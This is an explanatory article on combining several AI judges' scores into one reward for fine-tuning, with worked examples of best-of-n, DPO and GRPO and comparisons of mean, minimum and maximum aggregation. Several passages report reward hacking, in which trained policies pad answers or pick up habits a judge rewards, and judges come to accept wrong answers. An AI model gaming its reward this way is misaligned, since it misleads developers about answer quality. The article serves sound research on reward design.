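# Combining several AI judges' scores into one training signal: mean, minimum and maximum

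## How an AI judge's score becomes a training signal

In fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model that already writes fluent text so that it gives better answers. A short program can often check whether an answer in mathematics or programming is right, but most requests can't be checked this way. For example, no existing program can tell a good explanation of a diagnosis from a poor one. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model grade the answers. This model is called an AI judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). In reinforcement learning terms, the model being trained is the policy, and the number that training is meant to raise is the reward.

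A developer who doesn't trust any one judge alone can use several, but must then combine their scores for each answer into one reward, usually by taking the mean, the minimum or the maximum. The choice affects what the policy learns because of how training uses the scores, which is easiest to follow with a single judge.

### Judges and reward models

A judge is an ordinary language model with a special prompt. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) includes its judge prompt in full. The model receives the user's question, the answer and a rubric (a list of things a good answer to that question should do), with instructions to act as an expert evaluator and give an overall rating from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"). It must output only the number.

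A judge can also be shown two answers and required to name the better one, even when they are much alike. The judge then doesn't need a consistent standard for what earns a 4. However, scoring takes one request per answer, whereas comparing every pair takes six requests for four answers and 2,016 for 64. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported strong position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, in every judge it examined, and most of them favoured the first answer. A cautious developer therefore asks about each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures the bias by the gap between the two verdicts.

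A reward model does a similar job by different means. To build one, developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it returns a single number, then train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The standard recipe, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, assumes that the chance of answer *i* beating answer *j* depends only on the gap between their scores *r*:

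P(*i* beats *j*) = σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the marked pairs as well as possible. The reward model takes no written instructions, so changing what it rewards means retraining it, whereas a judge needs only a new rubric. The reward model's scores also have no fixed zero, so a 4 means nothing on its own, whereas a 4 from the judge above is labelled "good". This difference matters less for training than one might expect.

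### One prompt, four answers, three uses

Suppose a user asks why most coasts have two high tides a day. The policy writes four answers, and a judge scores each from 1 to 5. Answer A is right but thin, and gets a 3. Answer B starts well but then muddles the explanation, and gets a 2. Answer C is right and clear, and gets a 4. Answer D wrongly attributes one tide to the Moon and the other to the Sun, and gets a 1.

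The simplest use of these scores is best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Here n is 4 and the user receives C. The policy does not change, so this is not strictly training, but it puts similar pressure on the scorer because selection favors answers that the scorer overrates. Raising n increases this pressure. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used up to 12,500 answers per prompt in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

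Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, changes the policy, and it learns from pairs. A common way to build the pair is to take the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, which makes C the preferred answer and D the rejected one, and leaves A and B unused. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for such a pair, the quantity that training pushes down, as

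−log σ( β [ log(π(C) / π₀(C)) − log(π(D) / π₀(D)) ] )

where π(C) is the probability that the policy now assigns to answer C, π₀(C) is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and β is a constant. At first the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as C gains probability relative to D. The judge's scores appear nowhere in the formula. They settled which answer went on which side and then dropped out, so a pair scored 4 and 1 trains the policy in exactly the same way as a pair scored 3.1 and 3.0.

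Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, uses the scores themselves. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this reinforcement learning method, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates an advantage for each one. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. For the tide question, the mean is 2.5. The squared distances from it are 0.25, 0.25, 2.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25, so the standard deviation is √1.25, or about 1.12.

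| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +0.5 | +0.45 |
| B | 2 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| C | 4 | +1.5 | +1.34 |
| D | 1 | −1.5 | −1.34 |

The update pushes the policy hardest towards C and away from D. Answer A is mediocre, but it is still reinforced somewhat because the other answers scored lower on average. In a group that scored 5, 5, 4 and 3, A's score of 3 would have counted heavily against it. Real groups are usually larger than four. Liu and colleagues sample eight answers per prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

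### Only differences count

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result of any of these methods. For example, suppose a more lenient judge scores the same four answers one point higher, at 4, 3, 5 and 2. Best-of-n still returns C, and the DPO pair is still C and D. In GRPO, the mean also rises by one point, to 3.5, so each answer's distance from the mean stays the same, and so does its advantage.

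The constant can differ between prompts. A judge can score poems too low and algebra too high without affecting training, as long as it shifts the scores of all answers to a given prompt by the same amount. Errors affect the policy only when they differ between answers to the same prompt, such as an extra half point for length or for a confident tone.

GRPO cancels the scale of the scores as well as the offset, so doubling all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged. This is convenient, but it also magnifies small differences. A group scored 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 gets the same advantages as a group scored 3, 3, 3 and 4: −0.58 for each tied answer and +1.73 for the other. If the 0.1 difference is noise, the policy still learns from it as strongly as from a one-point difference.

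Ties cause the opposite problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that when most of a group has the same score, the advantages shrink toward zero, regardless of how many of those answers are wrong. This is true only of the tied answers. If 63 of 64 answers tie, each tied answer gets an advantage with a magnitude of about 0.13, while the remaining answer gets one of nearly 8. If all of them tie, the group provides no training signal.

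### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Training raises the judge's score, which is a proxy for quality. Reward hacking, also called overoptimisation, means raising the reward by exploiting the scorer's errors, without giving better answers. Coste and colleagues report that with reward models, true quality usually rises with the reward at first, then often falls while the reward keeps climbing.

Length is the familiar example. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its answers to medical questions grew from an average of 1,610 characters to 3,869. They then repeated the run with a penalty on length. The average came down to 1,815 characters, and the score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, went up slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. So the extra two thousand characters had bought nothing that the benchmark could detect. (The test cut answers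 off at 1,024 tokens, which is hard on long ones, so this is better evidence that the length was useless than that it did harm.)

The standard brake is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each answer, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. The average of these logarithms over the policy's own answers is the divergence, and it is zero when the two models agree. Training then maximises

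average reward − β × KL divergence

With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was under the starting model loses about 0.3 points of reward. Rafailov and colleagues say this penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. The accuracy argument applies to judges only by analogy, since nobody trained the judge on this policy's answers in particular. Still, one would expect any scorer to be least reliable on strange answers.

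The penalty leaves the result about constants intact. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known form of the policy that does best under this objective:

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Here *y* is an answer and *Z* is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant *c* to every reward multiplies both the numerator and *Z* by e^(*c*/β), so the probabilities don't change.

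Best-of-n has no penalty term, but it has a built-in limit on drift. Coste and colleagues use a formula that gives its divergence as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 0.64 for the four tide answers and only 8.4 for 12,500. GRPO has no such limit unless someone sets a penalty, and without one, more depends on the scores being right. *DeepSeekMath* used a penalty coefficient of 0.04. Liu and colleagues include the penalty in their objective but set its coefficient to zero in their short runs of 100 steps.

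### A pipeline with one judge

Training can depend heavily on a single judge, as it did for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built its preference data. The team had 24 models, from half a billion parameters to 675 billion, answer every prompt in a large collection. One judge, Qwen3-235B, then scored all 6,235,908 answers.

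The judge rated each answer four times, once each for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each rating, the team used the probability the judge gave each digit from 1 to 5 to compute the expected value, so 70% on 4 and 30% on 5 yields 4.3. These fractional scores produce far fewer ties than the single digits the judge would have printed. The team averaged the four ratings to get each answer's final score, then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt for DPO.

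After filtering, 245,898 pairs remained. The preferred answers averaged 4.90 and the rejected ones 1.13, so the two scores in a pair were usually far apart. The team trained the 70-billion-parameter model on these pairs, then ran a further round of DPO on the model's own new answers. The two stages together raised the model's average over the team's development benchmarks from 55.3% to 61.2%, so a single judge's scores can evidently be useful for training.

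The judge can also introduce a bias that nobody can measure from inside the pipeline. Qwen3-235B, the judge, was also one of the 24 models, and it supplied 21.6% of the preferred answers, more than any other model, although a larger relative, Qwen3.5-397B, had a slightly higher average score. Xu and colleagues say that they cannot exclude a self-preference effect. A bonus for the judge's own style would raise the score of only one answer in the group, so it would affect the pairs instead of cancelling out as a constant would.

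Four ratings from one model are not equivalent to ratings from four judges. Across the whole set, correlations between the four aspects ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the average is close to a single scale of quality. For the later round, they had a smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B, rate only helpfulness.

The main reason to add a judge from a different developer is that it might not share Qwen's preferences. But suppose the new judge gives answer C, the clear account of the tides, a 2 where the old one gave it a 4. The GRPO formula and the rule that picks the DPO pair both use one reward per answer, so the two scores have to be combined into a single number.

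## Why results change with the choice of a single judge

The developer with two conflicting scores for answer C could drop one of the judges, but the policy would then depend on which judge stayed. In a comparison of five judges, training with the best one improved the policy's medical answers twice as much as training with the worst. One judge that almost came first in medicine came last in science.

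### Five judges, one recipe

Liu and colleagues ran that comparison by changing only the judge between training runs. Their policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model not yet tuned to act as an assistant. They trained it with GRPO on two collections of questions, RaR-Medicine and RaR-Science, in which each question has its own rubric. Each run lasted 100 steps, with eight questions per step and eight answers per question, so the judge scored 6,400 answers in each run. The five judges were GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite from Google, DeepSeek-V3.1, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family as the policy. All five used the same prompt and rubrics.

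The medical test was HealthBench, in which a grader model checks each answer against a rubric. Liu and colleagues used its 3,931 English prompts and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The untrained model scored 0.257. After training, it scored 0.296 with Gemini as the judge, 0.309 with Qwen3-235B, 0.322 with gpt-oss-120b, 0.338 with DeepSeek and 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini. Every judge raised the score, but the gain ranged from 0.039 to 0.082. Qwen3-4B, the ready-made assistant version of the same model, scored 0.308, more than the model reached after a hundred training steps with Gemini but less than it reached after a hundred with DeepSeek.

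The 95% intervals extend about 0.01 either side of each score, so the choice of test prompts can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest scores. But the intervals come from resampling those prompts, so they don't include random variation between training runs.

### A different order in science

Liu and colleagues tested science performance on half of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. It has an answer key, so no grader model is involved. They averaged five training runs per judge. The average score was lowest with DeepSeek as the judge, at 0.345, followed by Gemini at 0.360. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.400, and one of the other two judges had the highest score, 0.406.

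This reversal rests on only a few questions. Half of the set is 99 questions, and the best and worst results were six questions apart. Liu and colleagues also ran a second test on all 198 questions, with one trained policy per judge and ten different orderings of the answer choices. The range there shrank to between 0.361 and 0.384. DeepSeek rose to third, at 0.380, and Gemini fell to last, below the untrained model's 0.370. It is safer to conclude that DeepSeek's strong result in medicine did not predict its rank in science, where the judges are hard to tell apart. These results don't justify calling it a bad judge of science.

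Overall scores also hide differences within each field. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek are practically tied overall, but the policies they trained have different strengths. Among the three judges that Liu and colleagues compared by theme, DeepSeek gave the best results on communication, emergency referrals, global health and asking for missing context. GPT-4o-mini gave the best results on complex responses, health data tasks and hedging, and Gemini did not lead on any theme. Results on GPQA also vary by subject. In physics, GPT-4o-mini's policy gained 11.2 points over the untrained model and DeepSeek's gained only 3.0, while in chemistry GPT-4o-mini's policy lost 2.4 points and DeepSeek's gained 1.3.

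All five trained policies scored lower than the untrained model on prompts that describe a real emergency. The drop ranged from 0.011 to 0.063, depending on the judge.

The pattern appears in more than one study and with more than one training method. *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a method that uses scores from three language models, and also tests each model's scores alone. All three beat ordinary fine-tuning, but the best one varied by training dataset.

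### The length limit and the grader

Answers grew to 3,869 characters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and two other judges led to longer ones. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, answers averaged 3,016 characters with Gemini as the judge, 4,260 with DeepSeek and 4,742 with gpt-oss-120b. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge reached this test's limit of 1,024 tokens in 97% of its answers, compared with about 4% for the untrained model.

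As a result, the ranking of the judges depends on how much room the test allows. Under the tight limit, gpt-oss-120b's policy scored 0.208, well below the untrained model's 0.266. In the main test, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 0.322 and came third. Gemini went the other way. Its policy wrote the shortest answers and was second of four under the tight limit, then last of five under the loose one. (The tight limit applied only to the sample of 1,000 prompts, but sampling can hardly account for a swing of eleven points.)

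Another problem is that GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader. A policy trained on its scores may have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, which would raise the policy's HealthBench score even if the answers were no better medically. To check, Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from an unrelated family, regrade the saved answers.

| Training judge | HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini as grader | HealthBench, GLM-5.3-Flash as grader | GPQA Diamond, shuffled choices |
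|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 0.384 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 0.380 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | – | 0.384 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 | 0.373 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 0.361 |
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | – | 0.370 |

Under the new grader, GPT-4o-mini's policy lost 3.1 points and DeepSeek's lost 0.7, which breaks their tie at the top and leaves DeepSeek clearly ahead. Liu and colleagues had also trained a policy with GPT-4o, which is larger and more expensive than GPT-4o-mini. That policy's score fell the most, from 0.335 to 0.285, level with Gemini's. The most likely explanation is that policies trained by GPT judges had picked up habits that a GPT grader rewards and GLM does not. Liu and colleagues did not regrade the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, so the check doesn't show whether the pattern extends to it.

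### What judges react to

These differences arise partly because judges have different biases, and of different strengths. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People and twelve AI judges chose the better answer in each pair on five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality). When shown the same pair in both orders, Qwen2.5-7B picked whichever answer came first 46% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so only 2% of the time. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. GPT-4o-mini was biased towards its own answers by ten points, but against those of GPT-4, an older model from the same family, by seven.

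Changing the prompt or the language changed how the judges ranked. Mikhailov and colleagues tested three wordings of the judge prompt on each of 35 combinations of seven languages and five criteria. The same judge came first under all three wordings in only 4 of the 35. With a single wording per language, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall result but led in only 12 combinations. Eight other judges led in the other 23, including Llama-3.1-8B, which was second from last overall. Some of this variation must be noise, since each language other than English had at most 200 pairs. Mikhailov and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with people but did no training, so their results don't show what a policy would learn from each judge.

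Judges can differ even in how they respond to citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare answers to scientific questions, then estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. On 12,249 pairs from the SciArena dataset, Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically as a judge, was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose an answer when its lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation. Gemma and Qwen showed no clear response to the number of citations but strongly favoured longer answers, which Skywork-Critic did not. On a second dataset, with only 169 usable pairs, no judge showed a comparable negative association with citations. These are correlations, so the real cause could be something that tends to accompany citations. This hardly matters for training, because the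 policy can raise its reward by changing anything that reliably goes with a higher score.

Biases like these matter most when the answers are otherwise close in quality. If one answer is right and the other is nonsense, nearly every judge will pick the right one, regardless of any length bias. Yin and Shi (2026), in *From Individual to Common*, had GPT-4o write two about equally good answers to each of 10,000 open-ended prompts. Two judges and two reward models then labelled the better answer in each pair. On older datasets with clear differences in quality, reward models agree on 80% to 90% of pairs. On these new pairs, the other three scorers agreed with Skywork-Reward, a reward model at the top of a public ranking, only 53% to 63% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%.

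Yin and Shi trained the same small policy separately on each of four scorers' labels. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, the untrained model had a win rate of 37.7%. Training on labels from the top-ranked scorer, Skywork-Reward, raised it to 48.2%, the lowest of the four results. The highest, 54.8%, came from Gemma-3-4B, the judge that had agreed least with Skywork-Reward. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, Skywork-Reward's policy scored 64.6%, compared with 60.0% for the policy trained on labels from the second reward model, ArmoRM, which had been slightly ahead on AlpacaEval 2.

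GRPO creates similar conditions because all the answers in a group come from one policy and often resemble each other. The judge's small preferences then decide which answer gets the highest reward, and GRPO magnifies their effect.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, came close to testing whether developers can simply use the most accurate judge. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model both to answer questions and to write the rubrics for grading the answers. A separate judge, which doesn't change during training, scored the answers against those rubrics. They repeated this with Qwen3 judges of six sizes, and measured each judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the policy's average score on twelve benchmarks. Most RewardBench 2 items ask for the best of four answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

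| Judge size (parameters) | Judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.1% | 67.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| 4 billion | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| 14 billion | 67.6% | 69.0% |
| 32 billion | 66.5% | 67.7% |

The larger judges were much more accurate, but training with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced the best policy. The smallest judge did no better than guessing on RewardBench 2, yet training with it produced a better policy than training with three of the four largest judges.

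This doesn't mean that small judges are better, because the 14-billion-parameter judge was only 0.3 points behind, and two programming tests account for 2.0 of the 2.8 points between the 1.7-billion and 4-billion judges. The judge also influenced which rubrics the model learned to write, so each policy was trained with different rubrics as well as a different judge. Li and colleagues raise the possibility that larger judges may handle vague rubrics better and so put less pressure on the model to write precise ones.

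Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model, scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, far above any of the judges. Yet the policy trained on its scores averaged 59.7%, the lowest of all the methods in the main comparison and 9.6 points below the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. Li and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation. An accuracy benchmark tests a scorer on answers that other models wrote beforehand, whereas training moves the policy towards whatever answers the scorer rates most highly, including ones it overrates.

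Size is also a poor guide across model families. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained a small policy on school mathematics with judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Late in training, the Qwen2.5 judge was accepting 47% of wrong answers, the Llama 3.1 judge 76% and the OLMo 2 judge 89%. Within each family, however, the larger judge resisted hacking better, which is a reason not to generalize much from the success of the 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

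A more accurate judge can be less useful as a reward. One reason is that accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, not whether its errors follow a pattern. Suppose one judge picks the wrong answer in 20% of pairs, at random, and another does so in only 10%, but always in favour of the longer answer. Over thousands of pairs, the first judge's errors push the policy in all directions and largely cancel, while the second judge's errors all push it towards length. The policy trained with the second judge is therefore more likely to pad its answers.

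In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) report 814 training runs that taught models either to answer factual questions or to decline. When a judge mistakenly rewarded a single wrong answer, the model memorised that answer for that question only. But when one judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, the model trained on its scores declined to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. This failure was not visible in the model's overall accuracy or overall refusal rate.

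Results also change because an accurate judge can give the policy nothing to learn from, as when it correctly gives equally good answers the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore proposes measuring a judge's rewards separately from its accuracy. It counts how often two answers in a group get the same reward, and how often all of them do.

Changing the judge doesn't always change the policy much. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept the questions, rubrics and starting policy fixed and found that a 32-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-235B and a Claude Sonnet model all produced policies of comparable quality. Its explanation is that, with a good rubric, a judge's general ability matters less than whether it can apply the rubric reliably and tell answers apart. That may well be right, though Liu and colleagues also fixed their rubrics and still found that results in medicine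 varied widely between judges. Even in the *QUBRIC* test, the Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers, and the policy trained with it reached the length limit more often.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Since neither size nor accuracy determines which judge to choose, a developer might try several and keep the one that does best on a validation set, a set of examples reserved for such choices. This is affordable on a small scale. Scoring one run's 6,400 answers cost Liu and colleagues about $1 with GPT-4o-mini and $3.47 with DeepSeek. However, the chosen judge's validation score will usually overstate how well it would do on new examples.

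Suppose each of five judges would agree with people on 70% of pairs in the long run. A developer tests each judge on 100 pairs. The standard error of each result, its typical distance from the true value, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The five results might therefore be 64%, 68%, 70%, 72% and 76%. The developer keeps the judge that got 76%, but on new pairs it will still agree with people 70% of the time in the long run.

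This overstatement is predictable. If the judges' errors are independent, the highest of five results lies on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value, which here is 5.3 points. Testing on 400 pairs instead of 100 would halve it. Trying more candidates increases it: twelve judges with three prompts each make 36 candidates, and the winner would then look almost ten points too good. (In practice the figure would be lower, because a judge makes many of the same errors under different prompts.)

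Real judges aren't equally good, so the test is still worth running. But if one judge's true rate is 73% and another's is 70%, the better one scores higher on 100 pairs only about two times in three.

A developer can get an unbiased estimate of the chosen judge's performance by choosing the judge on one set of examples and measuring it on another. Mikhailov and colleagues chose their judge prompts on the same comparisons they used for their results, and they acknowledge that separate data would have avoided favouring the chosen prompts. New examples correct the estimate, but they don't guarantee that the developer picked the right judge. If they come from the same dataset, they also don't measure how the judge does on other subjects, so a developer who chose DeepSeek for its medical results and confirmed the choice on more medical questions still wouldn't know how it does in science.

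The same effect matters when researchers compare an ensemble with "the best single judge". In Liu and colleagues' results, this is the judge that came first on the test itself. That is a demanding standard, because luck partly decides which judge comes first and a developer has to choose a judge before seeing the test results. Picking one of the five judges at random would have given an average score of 0.321 on HealthBench, compared with 0.339 for the judge that came first.

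## What the mean, the minimum and the maximum each reward

A developer who can't tell in advance which judge will train the best policy can keep several and combine their scores. Suppose *k* judges score an answer *y*, and *r*ⱼ(*y*) is the score from judge *j*. An aggregation rule is a function that turns these scores into one reward *R*(*y*), and three are in common use:

mean: *R*(*y*) = ( *r*₁(*y*) + *r*₂(*y*) + … + *r*ₖ(*y*) ) / *k*

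minimum: *R*(*y*) = the smallest of *r*₁(*y*), …, *r*ₖ(*y*)

maximum: *R*(*y*) = the largest of *r*₁(*y*), …, *r*ₖ(*y*)

An answer earns a high mean if it is good on balance, so a high score from one judge can make up for a low score from another. It earns a high minimum only if every judge finds it at least acceptable, and a high maximum if even one judge finds it excellent.

### Three answers and three winners

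Suppose three judges score three new answers, A, B and C, from 0 to 10. All three answers respond to the same prompt.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.00 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7.33 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 4 | 6.33 | 4 | 10 |

B has the highest mean, A the highest minimum and C the highest maximum, so the same nine scores give three different winners.

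The policy learns something different in each case. If the developer makes a DPO pair from the answers with the highest and lowest rewards, the mean gives B as preferred and C as rejected. The minimum gives A as preferred and C as rejected, and the maximum gives the same two answers the other way round. In GRPO, the advantages of A, B and C are 0.27, 1.07 and −1.34 under the mean, 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07 under the minimum, and −1.34, 0.27 and 1.07 under the maximum. The minimum and the maximum push the policy in exactly opposite directions. (They are exact opposites only because of the numbers in this example, but the two rules do tend to pull apart whenever judges disagree.)

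The rules also differ in which improvements they reward. Suppose the policy revises B and gains one more point from one judge. Under the mean, the reward rises by a third of a point, whichever judge gave the extra point. Under the minimum, the reward rises by a full point, but only if the extra point came from Judge 3, whose 5 was the lowest score. Under the maximum, only an extra point from Judge 1 raises the reward. Training on the minimum therefore pushes the policy to fix whatever its harshest judge dislikes, while training on the maximum pushes it to produce more of what its most generous judge likes.

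### When one judge fails

Suppose Judge 3 fails on answer A, for example by writing a paragraph instead of a number, and the program records a 0. A's scores are now 7, 7 and 0. Its mean falls from 7 to 4.67, which moves it from second place to last. Its minimum falls from 7 to 0, which moves it from first place to last and makes B the winner. Its maximum is still 7, so the ranking by maximum doesn't change and C still wins.

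If Judge 3 instead wrongly gives A a 10, the minimum stays at 7, but the maximum rises to 10, which ties A with C for first place, and the mean rises to 8, which puts A ahead of B. One score that is too high can't raise the minimum above the lowest of the other scores, and one that is too low can't lower the maximum below the highest of the others. The mean moves by a third of the error in either direction.

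A judge that fails on every answer does less harm to the mean than a judge that fails on only one. If Judge 3 gives all three answers a 0, the means are 4.67, 5.67 and 5.00, and B still wins because the other two judges' scores determine the order. But all three minimums are 0, so GRPO gets no training signal. A developer would soon notice this. A judge that fails on one answer in fifty is easier to miss, and under the minimum each failure puts even a good answer at the bottom of its group.

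### Half the gap

With two judges, a simple identity connects the three rules. Call the scores *a* and *b*. The larger score plus the smaller one is *a* + *b*, and the larger minus the smaller is the gap between them, |*a* − *b*|. Adding these two equations and halving gives the larger score, and subtracting them and halving gives the smaller:

max(*a*, *b*) = (*a* + *b*)/2 + |*a* − *b*|/2

min(*a*, *b*) = (*a* + *b*)/2 − |*a* − *b*|/2

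With two judges, the maximum is the mean plus half the gap between their scores, and the minimum is the mean minus half the gap. For example, scores of 9 and 5 have a mean of 7 and a gap of 4, which gives a maximum of 9 and a minimum of 5. Two scores of 7 have the same mean but no gap, so all three rules give 7.

The minimum therefore penalises disagreement and the maximum rewards it. If two judges' mean score stays the same, widening the gap between their scores by two points lowers the minimum by one point and raises the maximum by one point. Half the gap is also the standard deviation of the two scores, calculated as in GRPO, so with two judges the minimum equals the mean minus one standard deviation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) tried subtracting one standard deviation from the mean with larger ensembles of reward models.

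With three or more judges, the minimum depends on how far the lowest score lies below the rest. Coste and colleagues penalise disagreement differently, by subtracting λ times the variance of the scores from their mean. With λ at 0.5, the value that worked best in their best-of-n tests, answer A gets 7.00, B 5.89 and C 2.89, so A wins, as it does under the minimum. With λ below about 0.12, B wins, as it does under the mean. The developer can choose how much disagreement lowers the reward but, unlike with the minimum, an extra point from one judge can reduce it. For example, raising Judge 1's score for C from 9 to 10 lowers C's reward from 3.67 to 2.89.

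Cetin and Celiktutan (2021, *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*) extend the two-score identity another way, by taking the mean and subtracting half the average gap over all pairs of scores. In the example, this gives A 7.00, B 6.00 and C 4.33. They developed the method for networks that estimate future reward, and they note that the expected penalty stays the same as the number of networks grows. The minimum, however, tends to fall as judges are added, because a new score can lower it but never raise it.

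### Random errors in three judges

Suppose the judges' errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The highest score will tend to be too high and the lowest too low. For three judges and *s* = 1, *Moments of Maximum* (Finch, 2019) gives the average of the highest error as 3/(2√π), or about 0.846. The average of its square is 1 + √3/(2π), or about 1.276, so its variance is 1.276 − 0.846², or about 0.56.

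The maximum of three judges is therefore about 0.85*s* too high on average. By symmetry, the minimum is too low by the same amount. The mean is not shifted, and its variance is about 0.33*s*², compared with about 0.56*s*² for the maximum and the minimum. The shift in the maximum and minimum shrinks if the judges' errors are correlated, and disappears if all the judges make the same error.

The figures for other numbers of judges come from a statistical table by Teichroew, reproduced in *Optimizing for Rotisserie Fantasy Basketball* (2025).

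| Number of judges | Average shift of minimum or maximum | Variance of minimum or maximum | Variance of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00*s*² | 1.00*s*² |
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 0.68*s*² | 0.50*s*² |
| 3 | 0.85*s* | 0.56*s*² | 0.33*s*² |
| 5 | 1.16*s* | 0.45*s*² | 0.20*s*² |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 0.34*s*² | 0.10*s*² |

The minimum of ten judges' scores is about as noisy as the mean of three. If two answers differ in true quality by *s*, the standard deviation of one judge's error, a single judge ranks them correctly about 76% of the time. With three judges, the mean ranks them correctly about 89% of the time, and the minimum or the maximum about 83%.

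Subtracting the same amount from every answer to a prompt doesn't affect best-of-n, DPO or GRPO, so the shift of 0.85*s* matters only when *s* differs between answers. Suppose the judges nearly agree about a plain factual answer, with *s* at 0.5, but disagree widely about a joke, with *s* at 2. The minimum takes 0.42 points off the factual answer and 1.69 off the joke, so the joke has to be about 1.27 points better to earn the same reward on average. Under the maximum, the joke can be about 1.27 points worse and still earn the same reward on average. These figures assume normally distributed scores, but they don't depend much on that assumption. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) uses a bound that limits the shift for three independent scores to 0.89*s*, whatever their distribution.

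There is a good argument for penalising a wide spread in scores, which *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) tested on simulated robots. The system had to learn from a fixed record of past actions, without trying anything new. Several networks estimated each action's value, and training used the lowest estimate. These estimates varied more for random actions than for the kind of action in the record, so using the minimum penalised random actions much more heavily. Adding networks widened this difference. A developer might hope that judges likewise disagree most about strange answers, where they are partly guessing, so that the minimum keeps the policy away from those answers.

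But judges can also disagree about an answer they all understand. If one likes jokes in a medical explanation and another doesn't, their scores differ because they apply different standards, and taking the minimum discourages jokes without making the answers more accurate. An and colleagues' networks all estimated the same quantity, so their disagreement was better evidence of error.

They also mention the opposite approach, which favours actions with uncertain values so that the system will explore them. This makes sense when trying an action reveals its true value. It makes much less sense with fixed judges, because an answer that a judge overrates gets the same inflated score however often the policy writes it. This is a reason to be wary of the maximum. There is a better case for using the maximum with an ensemble of specialists, because a judge that knows only chemistry shouldn't be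 able to mark down a good legal answer. However, a developer could also send each question to the right specialist.

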